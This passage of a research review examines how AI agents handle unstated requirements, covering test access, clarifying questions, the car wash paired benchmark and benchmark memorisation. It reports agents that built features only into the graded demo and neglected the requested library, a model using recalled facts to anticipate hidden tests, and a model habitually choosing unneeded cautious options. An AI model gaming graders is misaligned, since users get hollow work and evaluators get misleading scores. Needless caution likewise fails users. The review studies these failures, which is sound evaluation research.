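The similar results, 19% and 20%, show that telling an agent what to do is often not enough. In one session with a shop owner, the agent knew that the change had to be reversible and wrote both the change and a script to undo it. It then tested the script, which undid the change, and never reapplied the change, so it delivered nothing. The results don't show that unstated criteria are harmless, because the agent could learn the requirements in both conditions and received feedback when it missed one.

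The gap between 19% and 45% is harder to interpret. Wang, Hou and colleagues aimed to select tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve normally but failed with the personal requirements, which may explain much of the gap. They also ran each condition only once.

### Giving agents access to the tests

Giving the agent the tests is the most complete way to reveal what a grader checks. When Zhou and colleagues did this on the 30-task subset of FeatureBench, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 10.0% to 60.0% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20.0% to 63.3%. Removing the function names had a far smaller effect. Tests reveal the expected results as well as the names, and they let an agent find and fix its mistakes, so they raise both q and e.

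A higher pass rate may not mean better work, though. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gave two agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for building web pages. It asked them to rebuild the table for Angular, a rival toolkit, as a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. Both agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The original table served as the specification, so the agents could look up how any feature should behave. The grader ran 222 tests that clicked and typed in a small demo application that displayed the table.

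In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 tests. The agents checked their work with their own simple tests, which didn't cover interactive behaviour. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it. The agents could have found the missing behaviours by using the original table, so these were inferable criteria.

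In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. In 11 of these runs, the final score was 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161.

The researchers then checked whether the libraries worked. In seven of the 12 runs, at least one of four features, such as sorting and selecting rows, existed only in the demo or had an unused copy in the library. In one run with GPT-5.5, the agent built no library and put everything into a single 1,758-line file. In another run, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own version.

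The instructions had explicitly asked for reusable parts rather than "monolithic demos", but the grader didn't enforce this requirement, which is the reverse of an unstated criterion. With the tests available, the agents met nearly everything the grader checked but often neglected the main thing the user had asked for. The agent running Claude did better than the one running GPT-5.5, with a demo that relied on the library for all four features in four of its six runs with test access.

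Ma and colleagues studied only one task, with three runs per condition for each model, so they can't say how common this behaviour is. The grader also made this behaviour easy, because the tests examined a demo that the agents wrote. A demo written by the researchers and relying only on the library would have exposed the missing parts. The researchers had to write such demos anyway to score the runs without test access.

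### Letting the model ask

In real work, people who are unsure what a client wants can often ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gives agents this option in one of three versions of SWE-bench Verified. The agent gets the full problem report, a summary that leaves out details, or the same summary and the chance to question a simulated user who has the full report. The models didn't ask anything unless the prompt explicitly encouraged it.

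In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on tasks from several benchmarks. They deleted one or two pieces of information from instructions that models had been able to follow, producing 285 incomplete tasks. Some models then got a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered only questions about the deleted information. The table gives results for SWE-Bench Pro and for MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

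| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Information deleted | Deleted, but the model may ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
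| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The size of the fall is weak evidence of how much omissions matter in general, because Pu and colleagues chose the tasks to get a planned mix. They ran models on each incomplete task and sorted the tasks into those where the models always failed without the missing information, those where they reliably worked it out, and those where the results varied. This is a practical way to find inferable criteria, but it uses models in place of the five hypothetical competent developers in Wang and colleagues' audit rule. A model might also seem to work out a missing detail of a public task because it remembers the solution.

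On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 79% to 69% when neither could ask the user questions, but GPT-5.2 won by 91% to 79% when both could. A benchmark with no user to question favors a model that guesses well over one that would have asked. Whether an employer should prefer the second model depends partly on how disruptive its questions are. GPT-5.2 asked the most, and a model grading the conversations judged that it asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything.

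The kind of missing information mattered too. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 still passed 92% of a small group of tasks that lacked background, such as which team "the team" refers to. It passed only 37% of tasks that lacked a rule or threshold, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer. When the model could ask questions, that 37% rose to about 78%. A model can often infer background from its files, but it can't tell from a customer database whether a manager ranks customers by revenue or by number of orders.

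How often a model asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts with the waiting user and 124 with the executive. Asking raised its average partial-credit score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. A model that doesn't ask may therefore have detected the missing requirement but judged it not worth interrupting the user.

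Two newer benchmarks give different results on how hard it is for models to get the missing information. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents that build software from scratch for a simulated client whose initial request is incomplete. In typical conversations, the agents' questions fully uncovered between 33.6% and 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents then stopped asking and started building without the rest.

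*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reports that models recover most of what the user wants and that the remaining failures are "rarely just failures to elicit information". Agents also introduce bugs, forget earlier requirements, and break working code as feedback accumulates. The two papers may disagree because their simulated users behave differently. The user in *SWE-INTERACT* inspects the work and keeps raising new requirements until the agent has heard all of them, while the client in *SWE-Clar* leaves it more to the agent to realise that there is something to ask about.

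## Paired questions with and without the unstated constraint

The experiments described so far mostly test whether scores rise when a missing requirement is stated. A paired question leaves the requirement unstated in both versions and changes one fact so that the requirement applies in only one. A model answering from habit tends to give the same answer to both versions, so paired scoring gives credit only when the answer changes correctly. The most thorough study of this kind grew out of a car wash question that spread on social media in February 2026.

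### The car wash question

A user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many AI models, then put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that 42 chose "walk" on a single attempt. When Opper repeated the question ten times per model, five models chose "drive" every time, and 33 never did.

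Many people thought that humans would fail too, so Opper had the polling firm Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", about the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5, which chose it in seven of ten attempts. Respondents only pressed a button, so some who chose "walk" may have answered in a hurry and others may have understood the question differently.

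A few models gave the right answer for a bad reason. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on its first attempt because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later attempts, it gave the same argument about food production each time but chose "walk".

### Whether "walk" is a reasonable answer

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a defender of the models who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". A better version of this objection is that people rarely ask questions with obvious answers, so a listener who reasons as Grice described might look for a situation in which the question makes sense, such as one where the car is already at the car wash and only its owner has to get there. In that case he should walk, and a model that says so has failed because it chose another reasonable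 reading.

The blog post *The Car Wash Test* replies that answering the question requires only "basic pragmatic inference". Someone deciding whether to drive presumably has a car with him, and the only car he has mentioned is the dirty one. If that car were already at the car wash, he would need a second car for the question to make sense.

The models' explanations also count against the objection. Wunderlich reports that the wrong answers all cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the other reading when it suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but an experiment also weakens the objection. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user profile with the car's model, location and parking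 status. The model's success rate rose from 0% to only 30% over 20 attempts, so uncertainty about where the car was can explain at most part of the failure.

At least one model went wrong by guessing what kind of question it was. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) describes an attempt from April 2026 in which DeepSeek R1 worked out in its written reasoning that the car had to be there and arrived at "drive". It then treated the question as a riddle and so answered "walk". When Horrocks tried again in May, after an update, R1 still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer.

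### Why "drive" is ambiguous

Suppose the man wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. His car no longer has to be there, so he might as well walk. Li and colleagues use this example to explain why a correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that a model noticed the car had to be there. A model that did notice will now answer "walk", while one that has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions will answer "drive" again. A benchmark containing only the original question gives both models the same score.

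For example, Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite chose "drive" in all ten of Opper's attempts, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in four. The small model's score is consistent with two explanations: it may have accounted for where the car had to be, or it may just tend to recommend driving.

Li and colleagues call the version with the constraint Active and the version without it Removed. Every question offers two actions. The constraint-heavy action is the one that the constraint calls for, such as driving. The other is the one that an obvious cue, such as a short distance, suggests. Two numbers then describe a model:

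- p_A is how often it chooses the constraint-heavy action in Active questions, where that is correct.
- p_R is how often it chooses the same action in Removed questions, where that is wrong.

The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always switches correctly has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as for a model that always says "walk" or tosses a coin. Averaging the accuracy on the two versions gives a score that is easier to compare with ordinary accuracy:

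balanced accuracy = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2

A model can make two kinds of error. Over-activation means applying a constraint that isn't there, and its rate is p_R. Under-activation means missing a constraint that is there, and its rate is 1 − p_A. Subtracting the balanced accuracy from the ordinary Active accuracy shows how the two errors affect the comparison:

p_A − ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)] = ½(over-activation − under-activation)

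Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates the performance of a model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, and understates it in the opposite case. On the paper's main benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, so it scored perfectly on the Active questions but took an unnecessary precaution in almost one Removed question in five. Its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91, which is ½(0.18 − 0) = 0.09 below its ordinary accuracy.

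Balanced accuracy gives both errors the same weight, though one can be much worse than the other. Walking to the car wash to have a car washed wastes the whole trip, while driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes only a little fuel. Someone who wants to know whether a model's plans will work might reasonably care more about p_A, but finding out whether the model responds to the constraint requires both numbers.

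### Changing the distance

In their first study, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read directly, and compared how likely each model was to answer "walk" or "drive". As a control, they asked the same question about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

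The models' preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance in nearly the same way as their preference for walking to the coffee shop. Distance should have made little difference to the car wash question if the models treated the need to bring the car as decisive. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model, both for the car wash and for two similar errands. Having to bring the car made every model more inclined to drive, by a roughly constant amount at all distances. But six of the seven models still preferred walking to the car wash when it was less than 200 metres away, and one of them preferred walking up to about three kilometres.

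The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. Li and colleagues think it was right mainly because it had only a weak initial preference for walking. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favored walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1. The constraint shifted its odds toward driving by a factor of about 12 on average, so it favored driving by about 5 to 1. The same model chose "drive" only once in ten attempts in Opper's test, so its success here may depend on the method.

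Li and colleagues expected a flat curve from a model that bases its answer on the constraint, which is a demanding standard. Someone who knows that the car has to be there has a reason to drive even 50 metres. Over ten kilometres, the distance is a second reason, so he could well be more confident about driving. A sloping curve that always favors driving, like that of GPT-OSS-120B, is compatible with the model taking the constraint into account. The six models that chose walking at short distances are better evidence of a problem.

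The method also measured the models' preferences immediately after the question, which gave them no chance to reason. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that failed the car wash question were typically small or had their "thinking" mode switched off. The study of distances describes the models' initial preferences, which longer reasoning might correct.

One of the two similar errands is also doubtful. The driver has a flat tyre, the tyre shop is 80 metres away, and the expected answer is to drive. But a careful driver might take the wheel off and carry it there, and elsewhere in the paper, driving on a flat tyre is an example of a plan that won't work.

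### A wider set of everyday problems

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). In 142 of them, an obvious cue suggests one action and an unstated constraint rules it out. In some of these, something has to be present, like the car. In others, the suggested method can't do the job, or a shop is closed or doesn't offer the service. Li and colleagues gave each prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and had another model grade the answers.

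The models answered 84.2% of the 142 constraint questions correctly on average. Accuracy was 61.5% on questions where something had to be present, compared with 82% to 93% for the other types of constraint. In 19 scenarios that came in several versions, average accuracy fell from 84.3% with a weak cue, such as a car wash two miles away, to 70.0% with a strong one, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door.

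HOB also has 141 prompts in which the constraint no longer applies, including one about the gift card. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these than on the constraint questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.9% to 63.0%, which suggests that some of its correct answers came from a habit of choosing the more cautious option.

However, the two versions often differed in more than the constraint. Their lengths differed by about ten words on average, and when Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs, only four met the standard they later set for a fair comparison. In the car wash pair, for instance, the first version mentions a road trip and the second a friend's birthday. A model might respond to any of these differences.

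### CORE-100 and its human raters

Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs whose two versions differ by only a few words. In one pair, a couch in the Active version becomes a lamp in the Removed version. The goal, the question and the two possible actions stay the same.

Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios and a pool of 22 trained volunteers. Five people judged each version of a scenario, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The raters could choose either action or say that both, neither or "it depends" was right. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The raters also had to be reasonably confident and find the text natural enough. Li and colleagues lowered the planned standard for naturalness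 from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale because no scenario that passed the other tests met it. They finalized each batch of scenarios before giving it to any model.

Li and colleagues rejected a scenario about releasing software without testing it because raters always disliked that option, so no small change to the facts could make it the better choice. The method therefore can't test precautions that are always right. They also dropped questions whose answers people might dispute, such as whether an urgent-care clinic could treat a fracture. Professional work contains many such questions, so results from these everyday scenarios may not carry over to it.

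The car wash scenario itself seems to have been rejected. HOB numbers it A1-001, and a candidate with that number failed validation after one rewrite. Li and colleagues do not record which part of the test the candidate failed. The raters may have disagreed about the answer or found the wording unnatural.

Ten models answered each CORE-100 question seven times by choosing between two labelled options, so a simple program could read the answers without judging them. The forced choice also kept models from saying that either option would work or asking for more information, as they might in a conversation.

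| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank by p_A | Rank by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 4 | 5 |
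| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – | – |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated their performance. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for selectivity overlap (0.74 to 0.89 for Opus and 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro). The difference between the strongest and weakest models is much clearer.

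Chance variation between attempts explains little of this. Opus usually chose the constraint-heavy action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and there were no scenarios in which it usually chose the other action in both. It seems to consistently prefer caution. Llama 4 Scout made both kinds of error, the first in 39 scenarios and the second in 19.

The original car wash problem also remained. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 when the constraint was that something had to be present, and at least 0.92 for every other type of constraint. GPT-5.4 got all the other types right but scored 0.47 on this one. A single average would not show that the model over-applied some constraints and missed others.

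Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but the comparison favors the humans because their own ratings decided which scenarios to keep. A scenario was kept only if at least 80% of its raters agreed, so their high score is partly a result of the selection. A new group of people would probably do worse. Many people in Opper's panel got a quick question with two buttons wrong.

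High selectivity also does not prove that a model thought about the constraint. A model could associate couches with vans and lamps with carrying by hand, and get both versions right without considering weight. Li and colleagues say that their claims concern the models' behaviour, not what happens inside them. Their pairs rule out a fixed preference for the cautious action, but other shortcuts remain possible.

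### Stating the constraint

CORE-100 includes two more versions of each Active question. One states the relevant fact, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. The other adds an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the colour of the couch's cover. The irrelevant detail had almost no effect on the scores, but the relevant fact raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-5.4's from 0.92 to 0.97.

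This suggests that these models could use the constraint once somebody mentioned it, and that their main difficulty was thinking of it. But this part of the test covers only cases where the constraint applies, so it can't show whether the added sentence would also make a model more cautious where caution is unnecessary.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Several researchers have tried to fix the car wash failure with better prompts. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. This raised its success rate from 0% to 85%. Jo asked only the original question, though, so the prompt might have helped the model notice the constraint, or it might just have made the model more likely to say "drive".

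In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same method succeeded in all 100 attempts when used alone. The study also tested it inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, where it succeeded in none of 20 attempts with the first and six of 20 with the second. With the second prompt, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. The other four correct answers did not mention the constraint. With that prompt, a correct answer was therefore poor evidence that the model had considered where the car had to be.

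Li and colleagues tested three general prompts on four models with CORE-100. The prompts were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model significantly improved selectivity after correction for multiple comparisons. In that combination, breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04.

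DeepSeek R1 also shows how an apparent improvement can disappear under paired scoring. When it listed the necessary conditions, its p_A rose by 0.026, which would look like progress on an ordinary benchmark. But its p_R rose by 0.036, so its selectivity fell slightly. A fourth prompt, which Li and colleagues did not count among the main tests, asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. R1's p_A hardly changed, so the prompt would have looked harmless on a benchmark with only Active questions, but its p_R rose by 0.31.

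The result for GPT-5.4 is less clear. Listing the necessary conditions had raised the share of HOB prompts it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, but on CORE-100 its selectivity fell by 0.04, which was not significant after correction. Li and colleagues present this as a fix that fails under paired scoring, but the prompt raised p_A on CORE-100 by only 0.004, so ordinary scoring would also have found almost no benefit there. On HOB, the prompt had also helped GPT-5.4 with questions where the constraint did not apply. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from other differences between the two benchmarks, such as forced choices and shorter edits.

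### A grader with the wrong constraint

Automatic graders can also misgrade paired questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of CORE-100 answers and told it about each scenario's hidden constraint. GPT-5.4 agreed with the simple program on all 360 answers to questions where the constraint applied, but on only 25 of 120 answers to the Removed questions, where it marked nearly every correct answer wrong. With neutral instructions that left out the constraint, it agreed on all 480 answers.

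The failing grader received the Active version's constraint even when grading the Removed version. In the gift card example, this would be like telling the grader that the car must be at the car wash and then asking it to grade "walk". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well GPT-5.4 grades with correct information, but it shows that a benchmark designer who uses the same grading notes for both versions could easily penalise models for noticing that a constraint is gone.

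HOB's own grader had correct notes for the questions without the constraint, but it was still least reliable on them. Two human annotators agreed with it on 87% and 75% of the answers to these questions, compared with at least 89% on the other types. This lower agreement also makes HOB's results for these questions less certain.

### What changed between versions of the paper

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Li and colleagues were more optimistic about prompts. The project page for *The Model Says Walk* (2026) still follows that version. It describes asking a model to list preconditions as "a zero-cost fix" that raises weaker models' scores by 6 to 9 percentage points. It also reports that 12 of 14 models did worse without the constraint, so Li and colleagues had already noticed the cautious habit but had not yet used it to check the fix.

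The later version splits HOB's results by question type. Llama 4 Scout's overall score still rose by 6.6 points with the prompt, but it rose by 29.8 points on questions without the constraint and fell by 9.9 points on those with it. The prompt made the model less cautious, and it missed more of the constraints that the prompt was supposed to help it notice.

Other claims also weakened. The first version reported that distance influenced the models' decisions 9 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. The later version reports that this ratio depends heavily on how researchers alter the question, and gives a range of 1.2 to 19 for another method. The measured agreement between human annotators and HOB's grader also fell, from a kappa of 0.95 to 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The later version is the better guide, especially because Li and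 colleagues had registered their main CORE-100 analysis in advance.

### Newer models

Li and colleagues collected the CORE-100 answers in July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and stronger models have since replaced most of those they tested. Some slightly newer models have answered the car wash question, but only in its original form.

In May 2026, Horrocks ran 51 tests through ordinary chat products and counted 21 failures. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. GPT-5.5 passed with its thinking mode on but failed with it off, giving the same wrong answer, word for word, as three older GPT models. Horrocks tried each combination of model and settings only once, so chance could easily have changed any single result.

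Opper has also published small polls in which each model votes once. In one, *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose "drive" and GPT-5.5 chose "walk". In another, similar one, GPT-5.5 again chose "walk", while the other three models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, chose "drive".

Some of these models may have passed because they had memorised the answer. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said the question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". GPT-5.5's failures show that this isn't true of every model and setting, but Horrocks also warns that Anthropic's models may have passed because the question was in their training data. A model that had only memorised "drive" would probably give the same answer about the gift card. That version is now public too, so researchers would need new pairs to rule out memorisation.

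## Tests for memorised answers and for answers given without the task

A model that saw a task's solution in training can supply a function name that the task doesn't state and that skill alone could not reveal. SWE-bench Verified is the best-studied case, because its problem reports, fixes and tests have been public for years. OpenAI has described a case in which a model almost certainly passed a task from memory, and other researchers have tried to measure how much familiarity with the projects adds to the total score.

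### A parameter from a later release

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which lets a set of web forms change existing records but not add new ones. The task description doesn't explicitly ask for this parameter.

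GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows where the name came from. The model mentions an edit_only parameter that was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django and notes that the task's code might be older than that. It then decides to add the parameter, commenting, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI concluded that the model knew Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version and date the parameter to 4.1.

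A programmer following Django's conventions would probably have chosen a different name, and might well have picked can_add, since the same forms already had options called can_delete and can_order. Memory explains this pass much better than skill does. The model may have recalled Django's documentation rather than the benchmark itself, but the effect on the score is the same.

To see whether other companies' models had also memorised tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with its own GPT-5.2-Chat, about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each answer. One model judged how much new information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce a reference solution or the exact wording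 of a problem report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

These examples show that the models had seen the material, but not that it helped them, because a model attempting either task normally would have had the same information. The lines that Claude Opus 4.5 recited, which the fix deletes, are in the project's code. The problem report that Gemini 3 Flash recited already contains the change that fixes the bug.

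OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the models remembered. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a similar test in which people revealed each problem report piece by piece and checked whether the model added details it had not been told. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorisation, because a model can sometimes work out a file name from the report without remembering it.

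### Why memory should help most when instructions say least

OpenAI also reported evidence that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen, because they have "additional information needed to pass the underspecified tests". The formula from the theory section, pass rate = q·e + (1 − q)·r, shows why this is plausible. Suppose that r is zero and that memory does nothing except tell the model what the grader wants, which raises q to 1. The gain is then (1 − q)·e. For a model whose code works 90% of the time:

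- If the instructions state the required name, q is already 1 and memory adds nothing.
- If the model would otherwise hit on the name one time in ten, memory adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Memory can also raise e by supplying the fix to a task that is clearly described but hard, so it helps on more than underspecified tasks.

The published evidence for OpenAI's claim is thin. The django example is a single transcript, and OpenAI did not compare pass rates on underspecified tasks that a model remembered with pass rates on those it didn't. If memory explains all 31 passes on nearly impossible tasks, it added about six percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses, and some of the tasks may have been easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought. Memory may also have helped with some of the other 469 tasks, so its actual effect could be smaller or larger than six points.

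### Naming the file without seeing the code

A partial-input test withholds something a solver should need and checks whether the model can answer anyway. Researchers can remove the passage from a reading question or the picture from a question about a picture, much as Krumm and colleagues removed the situations from their test for pilots. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a problem report and the project's name, but no access to its files, and asked which file needed fixing.

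OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The projects have about 760 Python files on average, so random guessing would almost never succeed. But random guessing is too easy a standard, because 27% of the reports give the correct location, and many others name a component that someone who knows the project could place. Liang and colleagues therefore left out reports that contain file paths or import statements and compared several sources of tasks:

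| Source of the tasks | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 66% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 63% | 65% |
| Newer reports, mostly from the same period or later than SWE-bench's cutoff, same projects | 50% | 47% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 47% | 42% |

Liang and colleagues see two effects here, memory of particular tasks and general familiarity with the 12 projects. The results fit the first better, because both models lost 13 to 18 points between older and newer reports from the same projects, but only another three to five on reports from different projects. The newer reports may also have been harder to place, which would explain part of the fall.

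A model that scores well without the code may still use the code when it has it. Someone who has maintained Django for years could name many of the relevant files from an issue report, but would still open them before changing anything. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. Memory could explain that, but so could an issue report that names the file or a keyword search that leads straight to it.

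A model that can name the file containing a bug may not be able to reproduce the fix. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix changes and asked models to rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answers that also occurred in the reference solution (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol). Claude Opus 4 scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer reports from the same projects. But o3-mini, which had named the right file for 68% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, scored only 3.6%.

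In another test, the models got only the code just before each changed passage, without the report or any mention of a bug, and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. An exact match on a long passage is hard to explain without memorisation. But some changes are only one line, and Liang and colleagues did not report the same test on newer tasks.

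Chance matters more in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option reading questions without the passages. If it either knows an answer or guesses at random, and k is the share it knows, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.40, so k = 0.2. The model can answer about 20% of the questions without the passage, half the raw score. It may have memorised those answers, spotted badly written wrong options, or known enough about the subject. It's impossible to tell which from the score alone, and only memorisation would mean the test had leaked.

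### The same tasks with different names

Chen and colleagues kept the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but disguised the projects. Their software consistently replaces the names of files, classes and functions, so Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. It also rewords the problem report, reorders parts of the code and rewrites the code near the bug without fixing it. Before grading, the software translates the agent's solution back so the original tests can run on it.

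| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The new names caused most of the drop, lowering the scores of the three models tested by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewording the report lowered scores by at most two points, so the models did not depend much on its exact wording.

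Names also carry information, so some of the fall may have happened because the disguised code was harder for anyone to understand. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that a QuerySet is a set of results from a database query, but she can't guess anything useful from the name LedgerSuite. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's pass rate stayed at 17.3%. That is evidence against the objection, but 17.3% is only about 19 solved tasks. If the pass rate had fallen as steeply as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a change of that size.

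Familiarity often seems to have saved the agents time instead of giving them the answer. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but submitted the same fix both times. For the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues categorised, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project. This matters for unstated criteria because an agent that already knows a project's conventions can skip the files where another agent would have to look for them.

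*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing only the file paths. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, found the right file for 62.3% of 300 tasks with the real paths and 42.0% with aliases. As with QuerySet, the aliases remove both a memory cue and a useful description of what each file does.

Memorised answers can also lower a score. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes a Chinese-language benchmark that subtly changes the conditions of well-known puzzles. Leading models of the time often gave the solution to the original puzzle, and their performance fell by more than half in some cases. Some models may have taken the changed condition for a typing error, which would be a reasonable reading, but adding instructions or worked examples did not solve the problem.

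Researchers could test OpenAI's claim about underspecified tasks directly with a similar change, by renaming edit_only in Django's hidden tests and leaving the instructions alone. A model that had relied on memory would still write edit_only and fail. Chen and colleagues did not report separate results for tasks with hidden names, so their results don't establish whether memory helped more on those tasks.

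### How much of the total score comes from memory

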